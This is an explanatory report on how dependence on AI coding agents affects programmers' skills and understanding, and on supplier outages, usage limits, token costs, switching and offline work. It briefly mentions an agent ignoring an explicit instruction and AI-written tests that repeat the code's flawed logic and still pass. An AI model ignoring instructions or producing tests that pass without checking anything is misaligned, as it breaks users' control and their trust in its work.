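Weighted by the number of people, the top three styles average 69% and the bottom three 33%, so half of these AI users did about as well as the people who worked without AI. But participants chose their own style, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Only two people used the style with the highest score, which is far too few to recommend it.

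Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. A senior developer who delegates everything while learning a new library may therefore miss as much as a junior would, though the senior has other skills to rely on.

The trial measured learning over about an hour and tested a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they demand less thought. They gave no later quiz, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap lasted. The participants had no reason to remember Trio afterwards, but someone who needed it at work might have gone back and learned it properly.

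### Understanding one's own code

*(Im)Paired Programming* tested a coding agent and asked participants about code they had just submitted. The researchers gave 54 computer science students at two US colleges up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

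Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then answered 12 questions about their own code and could see only the parts of it included in the questions.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Say which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a piece of your code is for | 63% | 86% |
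| Predict what would happen if a piece changed | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the two-choice question, so the agent group could barely recognise its own code. This matters less than the gap in explaining what the code was for, because people naturally remember lines they typed and a programmer can usually reopen the file. The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students can understand how a website behaves without knowing its code.

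Both groups then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the chatbot, and did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent group's better starting code raised its scores by about 18 percentage points, and its poorer understanding lowered them by about 20. The researchers did not assign understanding at random, so the second figure may include the effects of other differences between students. Still, the results suggest that a team could fail to notice for a while that it understands its code poorly, because the agent's code is good.

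The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better in both groups, but they produced more accurate first versions only in the chatbot group. An employer who looks only at finished work might therefore not be able to tell which juniors can program.

Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully showed better understanding. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78%, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. However, the careful reviewers also knew more beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. One student rarely reviewed the changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Students in the chatbot group still preferred the agent for a future task, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7.

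These students were working on a small project for extra credit, and few expected to extend it. Professionals who will have to repair their code later have more reason to read it.

Making people explain AI-written code can help them repair code later without AI. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), two groups of novices used the same AI to build equally functional programs, but one group had to explain the AI's code along the way. Both groups then had to repair a program without AI. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) gives the failure rates for this repair task as 39% for the group that had explained the code and 77% for the group with unrestricted AI. The repair needed no new knowledge, so the difference probably came from how well people understood what they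 had built.

People may feel most productive with AI when they check its code least. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who write programs for their research. The best predictor of how productive they felt with AI was how many lines of its code they usually accepted at once. Inexperienced programmers, and those who did less testing and reviewing, also tended to feel more productive. The survey can't show whether their code was worse, but feeling productive is a poor sign that someone understands their code.

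### No measurement of lasting skill loss

No published study seems to have measured lasting skill loss among professional programmers. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial learned less about something new, and those in *(Im)Paired Programming* understood less of one program. Neither study shows anyone losing an ability they had.

Vella and Blincoe ran their two surveys far enough apart for some skills to fade, but the surveys recorded only perceptions, and the researchers left the answers about skill development for another publication. In their comments, some participants said AI made new languages easier to pick up, while another wrote that it "destroys process of learning something new". The share of participants whose main concern about AI was maintainability rose from 3% to 19%. This could be an early sign that people are taking on more code than they can maintain, though the figure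 measures only their concerns.

There is better evidence that programmers practise some skills less. For *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) surveyed 48 programmers between June and September 2026. Each rated 26 activities and experiences twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. With AI, they reported breaking problems down less, searching documentation less, using a debugger less and talking less with colleagues about technical problems. They also felt less control over the code and its design. The differences were larger among the 34 with at least five years' experience. These programmers have lived through a bigger change, but they may also remember programming without AI as better than it was.

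Less practice is a reason to expect skills to fade. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which continuous exposure to assistive AI substantially reduced doctors' ability to do their work. The effect may not be the same size in programming, because the work differs from medicine. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones in a field where people train to an elite level, but its tests do not establish that AI caused the change. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, concludes that existing measurements can't determine whether AI erodes skill formation across the population. Usage records do not measure what people could do without AI.

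To settle whether using agents erodes programming skill, researchers would need to test how well programmers work without AI before they adopt agents and again a year or two later, along with similar programmers who have not adopted them. Both groups would then practice coding by hand for a month and be tested again, because a skill that returns within weeks is a much smaller loss. Programmers who have never used agents are now hard to find, so researchers might have to compare heavy users with light ones, which would provide weaker evidence.

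### Losing touch with running systems

Engineers who look after live systems describe losing their understanding of those systems before any skill fades. Great Circle (2026) explains how routine troubleshooting prepares on-call engineers to find the cause of a failure and restore service. An engineer who worked on a service last week may notice that something about it looks odd today, but would miss the clue if an AI tool had handled last week's problem. AI tools that summarise the discussion and analyse the logs during an incident can reduce engineers' awareness further. Over time, Great Circle argues, engineers who rarely troubleshoot by hand get worse at it, while the problems left for them get harder.

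InfoQ (2026) reports a discussion of the same problem, there called the "Leftover Principle". Suppose an engineer used to handle 50 incidents a year, of which 45 were routine. If AI takes over the routine ones, the engineer faces the five hardest with a tenth of the practice. They may also join after the AI has tried several things, and have to work out both the original fault and what the AI changed.

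When code breaks, the person who wrote it may be less able to help than before. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache acts out an incident in which an engineer uses `git blame`, a command that shows who last changed each line, to find the author of the broken code. The command still gives a name, but Kalache says that authors who prompted an assistant may not know what they wrote. In that case, neither the author nor the engineer on call understands the code.

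These are mostly arguments from experience, with no comparison of incidents before and after AI. Several come from people with something to sell. Kalache works for Rootly, which makes incident-response software, and the InfoQ discussion draws on Uptime Labs, which sells incident training. If AI resolves the 45 routine failures quickly, customers may be better off even if the other five take longer. For example, cutting each routine failure from an hour to ten minutes would save 37.5 hours of disruption a year. The five hard ones would each have to last seven and a half hours longer to cancel the gain. For a hospital or a bank, though, one very long failure may do more harm than many short ones.

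Engineers can replace some of the lost practice with drills, much as pilots train for rare emergencies in simulators. But an engineer who practices on an invented fault doesn't learn what changed in the real system last week.

### The comparison with compilers, calculators and electricity

Most programmers already depend on tools whose work they couldn't do by hand, and few people think this harms them. A compiler translates a program into instructions that the processor can run. Programmers once wrote those instructions themselves in assembly language, but as a speaker in a talk published by InfoQ asks, "who writes assembly anymore?" Few people do long division on paper now that they have calculators, and office workers go home when the power fails. By this reasoning, programmers can safely lose the ability to code by hand too.

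The argument needs three premises. The tool's output must be reliable enough to use without reading it, or at least easy to check. The tool must be available whenever people need it. Any checking must not require the skill that fades. If all three hold, it matters little if people lose the skill or have too much code to maintain by hand. For example, a web browser contains far more machine instructions than its developers could maintain without a compiler, which is not generally considered a problem.

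A compiler meets the first premise because a programming language defines what each statement means, so the translation is either right or wrong. Compilers contain faults, but so many programmers use the same compiler that someone usually finds them. A calculator also gets exact input. An agent gets a request in ordinary language, which leaves many decisions open, so it can write faultless code that implements the wrong decision. In the library example, a request to stop charging fines on the due date doesn't specify whether reminder emails should change too.

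Programmers who use a compiler keep the program they wrote and can produce the machine instructions again at any time, whereas those who use an agent usually keep the code it produced and lose the conversation that explains the decisions behind it. The next person to change the program has to start from that code, so a person or an agent has to understand it.

Agents also make plain mistakes. In the iximiuz Labs project, for example, an agent ignored an explicit instruction. Few respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey trusted AI output for important decisions.

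Tests can catch mistakes without anyone reading the code, especially if a person decides what they should check. But *From Vibes to Outages* (Kalache, 2025) warns that AI-generated tests can repeat the flawed logic of the code they test. If an agent wrongly treats a library book as late on its due date, it may also write a test that checks for a fine that day, and the test will pass. Relying on an agent's code without reading it already works well enough for a throwaway prototype, where a mistake does little harm. Even if agents keep getting better at programming, they would also need to get better at noticing when a request is unclear before people could rely on them this way for a payment system.

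### Whether the tool is always there

Hosted coding agents stop working more often than compilers or the electricity supply, and for more reasons. A compiler runs on the programmer's own machine and keeps working for years without anyone's permission. Electricity comes from a supplier, but in rich countries it rarely fails, and hospitals have generators for when it does. Programmers also can't use hosted agents for some work. *(Im)Paired Programming* gives the example of confidential projects.

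A short outage may not matter for ordinary work, because a programmer can review code, plan or talk to colleagues for an hour. When the power goes out, few people regret never having learned to use a slide rule, because they lose less time than the practice would have taken. The same reasoning can justify a programmer's decision not to practise coding by hand.

Relying on an agent always being available works less well for people who run live systems, because they can't choose when those systems fail. If a shared cloud service takes down both the product and the agent, the programmer needs the skill to fix the product unaided. A second supplier or a local model can reduce this risk, and a team can check whether it has a working backup by switching its usual agent off for a day.

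### Whether checking needs the skill that fades

A person who multiplies 19 by 21 on a calculator and sees 3,990 can tell that something is wrong, because the answer should be near 400. Estimating is easier than long multiplication, so people who have forgotten how to do long multiplication can still check the answer. Some programming is equally easy to check. For example, a librarian who has never written code can see whether a program charges a fine on the due date.

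Other faults don't show on the screen, such as the security hole that an experienced developer found in the profile pages at iximiuz Labs. To find such a fault without another tool, someone has to read the code and think about what could go wrong, which is close to the skill that agents replace. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the people who relied on AI fell furthest behind the others in debugging, so they may be worst at this kind of checking.

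Another model can do some of the checking. It may find faults that a tired reviewer would miss, and as models improve, people may have less to add. But someone still has to choose between two models that disagree, and if both miss the same fault, there will be no disagreement to alert anyone to it.

The InfoQ speaker connects this to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She worried that automated systems worked well partly because the people watching them had once done the job by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Today's senior programmers are like those earlier operators. Agents seem safe when senior programmers use them, but this is weak evidence that agents will be safe when used by people who never learned to code without them.

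### Reading and design instead of typing

Defenders of the comparison can accept much of this and still argue that the skill that fades is typing code, which matters less than reading and design. Shen and Tamkin's study gives this argument some support. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of the quiz so that small syntax errors, which a search can fix, would not lower scores. Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing alone taught them little. Those who asked only about concepts did much better than those who had AI write everything.

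Programmers who use agents won't necessarily keep their skill at reading and designing code. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how developers used to learn as they solved problems, by searching for an answer, comparing possible solutions and writing one they could justify. An agent now does most of that. The programmers whom Mali and colleagues surveyed reported that they broke down problems less and had less control over design. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, even careful reviewers understood their code less well than students who had to write it.

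Assembly language suggests a compromise. A few specialists still read it, for example to build compilers or study malicious software, and everyone else relies on them. Programming could go the same way, with a few people who can work without an agent and many who can't. That would require enough specialists to handle urgent failures, and employers willing to train them even though agents do the work more cheaply. The specialists would also have to work on each team's code without having seen it before, which compiler specialists rarely have to do.

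Programmers can also practise as they work by asking the agent to explain its choices, predicting the cause of a fault before asking for a fix, or writing some features by hand. A smaller model's mistakes may push them to review more carefully. Anthropic points to learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT that are meant to build understanding, but its trial did not test them, and a programmer in a hurry can switch them off.

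## When the supplier fails, sets limits or raises prices

Supplier dependence means relying on a company that can fail, raise prices, set limits or withdraw a model. Expert programmers lose access to a hosted agent at the same time as beginners, though those who can still write code by hand have more to fall back on. Suppliers' own status pages, which log faults and repairs, are the best records of these failures. News reports and forums describe what programmers did during them.

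### Half an hour on 10 September 2025

At 12:28 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, 10 September 2025, Anthropic announced that its main services were down. Slashdot's *Developers Joke About 'Coding Like Cavemen' As AI Service Suffers Major Outage* (2025) reproduces an Ars Technica report on the outage. Users lost access to Claude.ai, Claude Code, the management console and the API, which other programs use to reach the models. Anthropic announced a fix by 12:55 p.m.

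Davis (2025), in *Anthropic reports outages, Claude and Console impacted*, reports that users started complaining at about 12:20, so they were without the service for roughly half an hour. IsDown's copy of the status updates, *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), lists the outage as lasting about an hour because Anthropic kept the incident open while it monitored the fix.

Some users in Europe had already had trouble that day. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.0* (2025) describes a fault in one model that lasted from 06:53 UTC, about the start of the working day in Paris, to 09:25. Anthropic posted the first notice 39 minutes after the fault began. Until then, a programmer could easily have looked for the problem in their own code or connection.

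### 2 and 3 March 2026, and the week after

Claude had outages on Monday 2 March 2026 and again the next day. Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, a summary of a Business Insider article, reports that dozens of users remarked on Reddit and Discord how much they relied on the tools. It is evidence of how programmers reacted but not of how much time they lost, because it doesn't give the length of either outage.

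A software engineer at Meta switched to tasks that didn't involve coding, expecting writing code by hand to be slower. The engineer thought they might still have the skill, but said using a model had become "a single button action" even for the simplest things.

On 11 March, a database slowed down after routine maintenance, and from 14:17 to 17:11 UTC people could not sign in to Claude Code or renew an expired sign-in, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). The API worked throughout. Programmers who were already signed in could presumably keep working, but anyone whose sign-in expired at 14:30 had to wait more than two and a half hours to renew it.

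### Three suppliers on 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, all had failures that overlapped. Times are in UTC.

| Supplier | Services hit | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude.ai, API, Claude Code, Claude Cowork | 13:23 | 16:16 | 2 h 53 min |
| SpaceXAI | Grok's API, website and mobile apps, and Grok on X | 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 h 37 min |
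| OpenAI | ChatGPT, Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 h 12 min |

The start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, which also reports that some Claude models took longer to recover. Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three suppliers had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, which matches the time from OpenAI's first errors to Anthropic's recovery.

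The 93-minute figure may overstate how long Codex users were cut off. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a routing error at 15:17, 34 minutes after it began, and later recorded another period of errors. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's log, which lists a single incident from 14:58 to 16:55. "Elevated errors" means that more requests than usual failed, so some users may have noticed little.

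Claude didn't fail completely either. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog critical of AI, acknowledges that the Sonnet model kept working while Opus returned errors, and that existing sessions often survived. Google's Gemini probably kept running for most people. Lyon's *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (2026) says that hundreds of users reported problems with Gemini, but Google's status page showed none.

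Some programmers who had never dealt with SpaceXAI lost features too. Lyon quotes a notice from Cursor about degraded service in its Grok models, cloud agents and review agents. Programmers who buy a tool from another company still depend on whoever runs the model behind it.

Users could also struggle to tell which services were working. Duke University's IT status log, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), first listed a problem with OpenAI and added Claude at 15:29 UTC, two hours after Claude's errors began. Until then, a reader of the log might have switched from ChatGPT to Claude without knowing that Claude was also failing.

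### Jokes and lost work

The best-known reaction to these outages is a joke about cavemen. On the day of the September 2025 failure, a Hacker News user recalled someone's earlier complaint about having to write code "like a caveman from December 2024". A developer makes much the same joke in a Briefly headline from six months later. Posting it had become standard when Claude was down, and it is weak evidence about whether anyone wrote code by hand that afternoon.

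Other comments were boasts or complaints about people who use AI. One Slashdot reader wrote that productivity "actually went up" during the September failure, and another claimed that real developers hadn't noticed it, but neither gave any figures.

The more informative comments describe what someone did or lost. The Meta engineer did other work. A Slashdot reader who programs in RPG, an IBM language, always keeps several AI tools available. During a Claude failure on 24 August 2026, one user was willing to wait but objected that failed requests used up part of a usage limit. None of these sources includes a serious first-hand account of someone going back to coding by hand, though anyone who managed it would have had less reason to post about it.

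A supplier's failure can put finished work at risk as well as delay new work. *Is Google AI Studio reliable for developers?*, a developer's post about a failure of Google's tool for building applications with its models, lists projects that opened blank, apps that disappeared after a migration and changes that no longer reached GitHub. The work was at risk because the tool hosted the projects as well as the model. With an agent such as Claude Code, the files stay on the developer's laptop.

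Even this list doesn't show how many hours of work anyone lost. A company could estimate that from its own records by comparing the number of pull requests merged during outages with the number merged during the same hours in other weeks. It would need to keep tracking the teams for several days after each outage, because some of the missing work would be delayed rather than lost.

### What an uptime figure means in hours

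Uptime is the share of time that a service is available. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so 99.5% uptime means 3.6 hours of downtime.

| Uptime | Downtime in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes |

How much the 3.6 hours of failures disrupt work depends on when they happen. Someone who works eight hours a day on 22 days of the month is at work for 176 of its 720 hours. About 53 minutes of the 3.6 hours would fall in working time if failures came at random, but nearly all of it could if they came when demand was highest.

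Some users suspect the second. After the September 2025 outage, one commented that Claude began to fail whenever the US working day started, and a user in Britain said that it worked well in the early morning and then "slowly turns to treacle". The main failures described above happened during the US working day, but failures at that time also attract the most news coverage. The Sonnet fault earlier on the day of the September outage began in the middle of the night in the US.

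Uptime figures also depend on which faults count as downtime. The AI Downside's *Claude Keeps Going Down, and Anthropic's Own Status Page Says So* (2026) counted about 20 incidents in the first 24 days of August 2026, most of them well under three hours. If they averaged an hour and didn't overlap, Claude had some kind of fault for 3.5% of the time. Many incidents affected only certain models or a fraction of requests, so this doesn't mean uptime was 96.5%. Claude Code retries failed requests, so a programmer might notice only that the agent is slow during some of these incidents.

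### The cost of a two-hour outage

Suppose 20 developers lose their agent for two hours, 60% of their work needs it, and they can postpone half of that work without loss.

| Step | Calculation | Developer-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Working time during the outage | 20 × 2 | 40 |
| Work that needs the agent | 40 × 0.6 | 24 |
| Work they can't postpone | 24 × 0.5 | 12 |

The developers lose 12 hours in total to the outage, or 36 minutes each. At an assumed $100 an hour, the lost time costs $1,200. In general, *N* developers without the agent for *h* hours lose *Nha*(1 − *p*) hours of work, where *a* is the share of work that needs the agent and *p* is the share of that work they can postpone.

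The result depends heavily on the two percentages, which are guesses. The loss rises from 12 hours to 27 if the team needs the agent for 90% of its work and can postpone only a quarter of that. It falls from 12 hours to six if the 20 developers can do the urgent work by hand at half speed. The formula also leaves out the time needed to get back into an interrupted task. At 15 minutes per developer, that would add five hours to the original 12.

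An average also doesn't show who loses most. A team with no deadline may lose almost nothing, while an engineer trying to restore a failed payment system can't postpone the work.

### When a second supplier helps

A second supplier is most useful if its failures are independent of the first one's, so that it is no more likely to be down when the first is down than at any other time. Suppose each has an uptime of 99.5%, which means about 3.6 hours of downtime a month. If their failures are independent, the second is down for 0.5% of the first one's downtime, so a team is without both for only about a minute a month. The benefit shrinks quickly if the two tend to fail together.

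| Share of the first supplier's downtime when the second is also down | Time with neither in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent failures) | 1 minute |
| 10% | 22 minutes |
| 50% | 1.8 hours |
| 100% | 3.6 hours |

At first sight, the 93 minutes of overlapping outages on 3 September look like strong evidence that the suppliers don't fail independently. If three suppliers each had 99.5% uptime and failed independently, all three would be down at once for an average of about a third of a second a month. At that rate, 93 minutes of overlap would take about 1,400 years to accumulate.

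But the 93 minutes include periods when only some requests failed, so 99.5% is the wrong figure to use. If each supplier had some fault 3.5% of the time, as in the rough estimate for Claude in August, chance alone would produce 93 minutes of faults at all three suppliers at once about every four years. It would happen more often if all three tended to fail at busy times of day. So coincidence is a reasonable explanation, though a common cause is also possible.

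Shared computing centres are one possible cause of the outages. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Other companies evidently used the centre, but this doesn't establish that its outage took down Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem without naming an outside provider, and OpenAI blamed its own routing error. CircleID reports that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, which many online services rely on, showed no major incidents on their status pages.

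The AI Downside also raises the possibility that users who leave a failed service could overload the next one. That would fit the timing of OpenAI's trouble, which started 80 minutes after Claude's. It fits Claude and Grok less well, because their failures began only seven minutes apart. If such overloads happen, a backup is least reliable when many users are switching to it.

CircleID points out that separate failures in the same few hours can do much the same harm as a shared one, so the cause of simultaneous outages makes little difference at the time to a team whose only plan is to switch between hosted models. The cause matters more when choosing a backup. A team that knows two suppliers share a computing centre can avoid relying on both, but it can't prevent separate failures from happening at the same time.

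### Usage limits that run out early

On 6 March 2026, Codex users began to reach their usage limits too soon. OpenAI found a fault that was using up their allowances too fast, and IsDown's *Issues with Increased Codex Usage Rate* (2026) reports that it lasted six and a half hours.

An outage can also use up part of a user's allowance. The Claude user who was prepared to wait on 24 August reported losing 23% of a five-hour limit to requests that returned only a "server is busy" message. The AI Downside presents this as one user's report and could not check the meter. If the report is right, the outage left the user with less time to work with Claude even after the servers had recovered.

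Limits are harder to plan around than they look, even when the supplier counts usage correctly. One long repair can use more of an allowance than several short ones, so a team planning its week has to guess which jobs will be difficult.

### Prices and employers' budgets

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicted in June that AI coding would cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, because developers are using more tokens and suppliers are moving from a fixed price per user to charges based on use. In IANS's *AI coding costs likely to exceed average developer salaries by 2028* (2026), Gartner analyst Nitish Tyagi says developers tend to put speed and convenience ahead of cost. According to the same article, many suppliers don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens.

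A fixed price per user puts the risk of heavy use on the supplier. Twenty subscriptions at $100 a month each cost $2,000 a month, however much the developers use their agents. When the supplier charges by usage, the employer carries that risk, and its bill can rise even if prices stay the same.

Usage at OpenAI shows how high such a bill could go. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 240 working days, that comes to $576,000. At the September price of Claude Fable 5.1, one day's usage would pay for about 550 bug fixes the size of the library example, even without the discount for repeated text.

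Most employers are far below this figure. AI would have to cost $500 a day to match the salary of a developer earning $120,000, and that is about a fifth of what OpenAI's median researcher uses. OpenAI also presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models. This gap is a reason for caution about large gains reported by suppliers' own employees, who may be able to use agents in ways that would quickly exhaust a customer's budget.

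In a US survey published on 28 July 2026, EY (2026) found that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs. EY advises companies on such decisions, so it has an interest in the subject. A few months earlier, employees at Meta had been competing to use the most tokens. A programmer used to working without a budget may find a new cap on tokens harder to accept than one who has always had a cap.

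How much a supplier can charge depends partly on whether its customers can leave. The four programmers in the earlier example have 800 features, which would need ten people to maintain by hand. If only one company sold a good enough agent, they might pay it almost as much as six extra salaries. If a rival sells an equally good one, the first company can't charge much more than the rival does. A second supplier can therefore protect a team against price rises even if the two often fail on the same day.

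### Unlimited AI or a 10% raise

*A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* (Hale, December 2026) reported on developers who said they would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise in 2027. The phrase "shockingly high" doesn't give a percentage and could describe a minority.

On a salary of $120,000, the 10% raise is worth $12,000 a year before tax. That would buy ten years of a $100-a-month subscription, but only five days of AI at the rate OpenAI's median researcher uses it. A light user would do better to take the raise and pay for a subscription, while a heavy user might prefer the AI access, especially if the employer judges people by how much they produce. METR's respondents also said they would give up part of their salary to keep AI tools.

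In all these cases people are only saying what they would choose, without actually giving up pay. Some may prefer the raise because they expect their employer to provide AI anyway, while others may prefer "unlimited" AI because they fear a cap is coming.

Chinese employers have started to offer something similar. *AI提效红利怎么分？* (郭, 2026), an article on how to share the gains from AI, describes a survey of workers in general by the recruitment company Zhaopin and Peking University, in which 44.3% wanted their employer to give them an allowance of computing power or tokens, slightly fewer than wanted training (46.2%). Alibaba gives employees a token allowance, and companies including the retailer Miniso have announced "unlimited tokens" for all or for outstanding staff. An employer's allowance ends with the job, so workers who rely on it depend on their employer as well as on the supplier.

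### Withdrawn access

An employer can also take away an agent that is working normally. Shortly after April 2026, Microsoft announced that most of its engineers would have to move from Claude Code to Copilot CLI. These engineers had a replacement, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no sign that people produced less with it. But the engineers had not chosen the switch, and not all habits and settings built around one harness carry over to another. Paying for their own subscription doesn't help employees if the employer forbids using it on company code.

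A new model can have a similar effect if users find it worse than the old one. In *Claude Code used to be the obvious choice*, the technology blogger Belshaw describes building many small web tools with Claude Opus 4.6 and then finding Opus 4.7 slower and less capable. This is one person's untested impression, but it was enough for Belshaw, who was already uneasy about relying so heavily on one American company, to move most of the work elsewhere.

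### Switching suppliers and what it costs

Belshaw's new setup is a common defence against dependence on a single supplier. It uses OpenCode, a harness that accepts models from many suppliers, and OpenRouter, which gives access to them through one account. Belshaw switched from a $100-a-month Claude plan to a cheaper one, kept for writing specifications, where a large context window helps, and moved most of the coding to models such as Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemma 4 31B.

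To switch, Belshaw had to recreate two Claude Code commands, `/handoff` and `/catchup`, and gave up a graphical interface for a plain terminal, which turned out to be faster and less distracting. One favourite plugin already worked with any harness. Belshaw builds small tools independently, so a company with a large program and strict security rules would probably find switching harder.

OpenRouter can also fail, and a team that sends every request through it can lose access to all its models at once. Keeping a direct account with at least one model supplier avoids this, but adds another bill and another password to protect.

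A full second subscription may not pay for itself through avoided outages alone. At $100 each, 20 spare subscriptions cost $2,000 a month. If the first supplier is down for 3.6 hours of working time, the earlier assumptions give a loss of 21.6 developer-hours, or $2,160. If those 3.6 hours fall at random times instead of all within working time, the loss is about $530. An account billed by the token is a cheaper reserve because it costs little until someone uses it.

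Using a second supplier takes work as well as money. The supplier will receive the company's code, so someone has to approve its terms and security. Standing instructions written for one harness may need to be copied to the file name that another uses. The second agent also starts without the first one's conversation. In the library example, it would find the edited `fines.py` on the disk but no explanation of the edit, and would have to run the tests to find out what remained to be done. Frequent commits and a short written plan help a person who takes over as much as they help a second agent.

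Switching also takes time, and many outages are short. If a programmer needs 20 minutes to sign in to another service and explain the task, switching during a half-hour outage saves ten minutes at most. Doing other work is usually better unless the backup is ready to use.

Ticong suggests testing this by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Employees should then be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting prompts or waiting for engineers to change settings. The test can reveal an expired password or a missing permission before a real outage.

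Smaller measures help with particular failures. On 3 September, some Claude users could switch from Opus to Sonnet without changing supplier. On 11 March, a programmer with an API key already set up could probably have kept working while sign-ins failed, but would have paid by the token. Neither measure would have helped in September 2025, when the API went down along with everything that depended on it. A local model would still have run, though it can do less than the large hosted ones.

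## Working without a connection

A programmer who goes offline loses access to every hosted model, so having a second supplier doesn't help. They also can't read online documentation or download packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers build on. In the library example, the repair needed only files already on the laptop. If it had needed a new package for handling dates, even a local model couldn't have downloaded it.

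People often know in advance that they will be offline, so a passenger can download documentation and packages the night before a flight. Supplier outages rarely come with such warning, but they affect many colleagues and competitors at once. When only one person loses a connection, everyone else keeps working and meetings go ahead. Dan Q's *Two Days Offline* describes a home connection that failed in late 2025, 15 minutes into three and a half hours of meetings. Another member of the household, who was overseeing a major project from 5 a.m. the next day, had to arrange emergency access to her office.

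### S. Anand's flights

On 30 March 2024, the programmer S. Anand wrote in *From Laptops to Chatbots* about losing the ability to code on flights. This had happened several times before, and Anand had found a way around it each time.

| Since | What Anand needed | How Anand managed on flights |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A laptop | Always carried one |
| 2005 | Power | Used dark mode and other power-saving features, and learned to find hidden sockets |
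| 2007 | Documentation | Kept offline copies |
| 2010 | Notes | Synchronised them automatically |
| 2014 | Code libraries that web pages usually load from the internet | Kept copies on the laptop |
| 2023 | The latest code from GitHub, after getting a second laptop | Downloaded it by hand before each flight |
| 2024 | ChatGPT | Had no solution yet, but planned to get a small local model |

Anand could carry or copy everything on the list except ChatGPT. Downloaded documentation is the same as the web version, but a small local model is weaker than a hosted one.

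Anand wrote, "Now I've forgotten how to code," but the example was much narrower: an SQL query that had to put rows with a duration of zero in one group and all the others in a second. In several common databases, the clause Anand needed is `GROUP BY duration = 0`. Anand knew what the query should do but couldn't remember how to write it, so a page of SQL documentation might have been enough.

Programmers had trouble working offline before they had AI. *Coding on the (United) Plane* (2018) recommends a site that lets people store documentation for more than 250 languages and libraries in their browser. It also points out that passengers could search Google for a question and read the preview of an answer without paying for United's wifi.

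Even careful preparation can fail. In *I Tried Working at 30,000ft*, a developer named Sam, who doesn't mention AI, describes copying two projects, their packages and a database to a laptop before a flight. Sam planned to write some simple tests and had written hundreds in the previous few months, but couldn't remember how to share starting data between them. The answer was in recent code on a remote server. The next day Sam found in the documentation that the fix was a capital letter and one missing line. Restoring an old login page then required packages that weren't on the laptop, and the second project went no better. Sam finished neither task, though two later flights went well.

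### What frustrates people who work by hand

It is hard to find detailed accounts from 2025 and 2026 by professionals who normally use agents but coded by hand while offline. In *Running Local AI Models for Coding in 2026*, a developer who pays for Claude and Cursor describes three hours without internet on a flight from Bucharest to London. The developer realised that their whole way of working depended on someone else's servers, and wrote that this "bothered me more than it should have". The developer doesn't mention a task that went wrong.

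Forgotten syntax is the best-documented practical frustration of working offline. Travellers rarely mention slow typing, perhaps because they have to stop to look something up long before their typing speed limits them. Unfamiliar code is another plausible cause of frustration, since *(Im)Paired Programming* reports that students who had built a website with an agent could barely recognise their own code. But none of these travellers describes failing to understand a file that an agent had written.

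Programmers may also be frustrated because they know that the agent could do the job in minutes. The clearest evidence comes from METR participants who were online but held back tasks they might have had to do by hand. On a flight, the same feeling can be a sensible judgement about how to use the time. Suppose a programmer with two hours offline can either write a new feature or review a colleague's change. The feature would take two hours by hand or 15 minutes with an agent after landing, while the review would take two hours anywhere. Doing the review on the plane therefore saves two hours of work the next day, compared with only 15 minutes for writing the feature.

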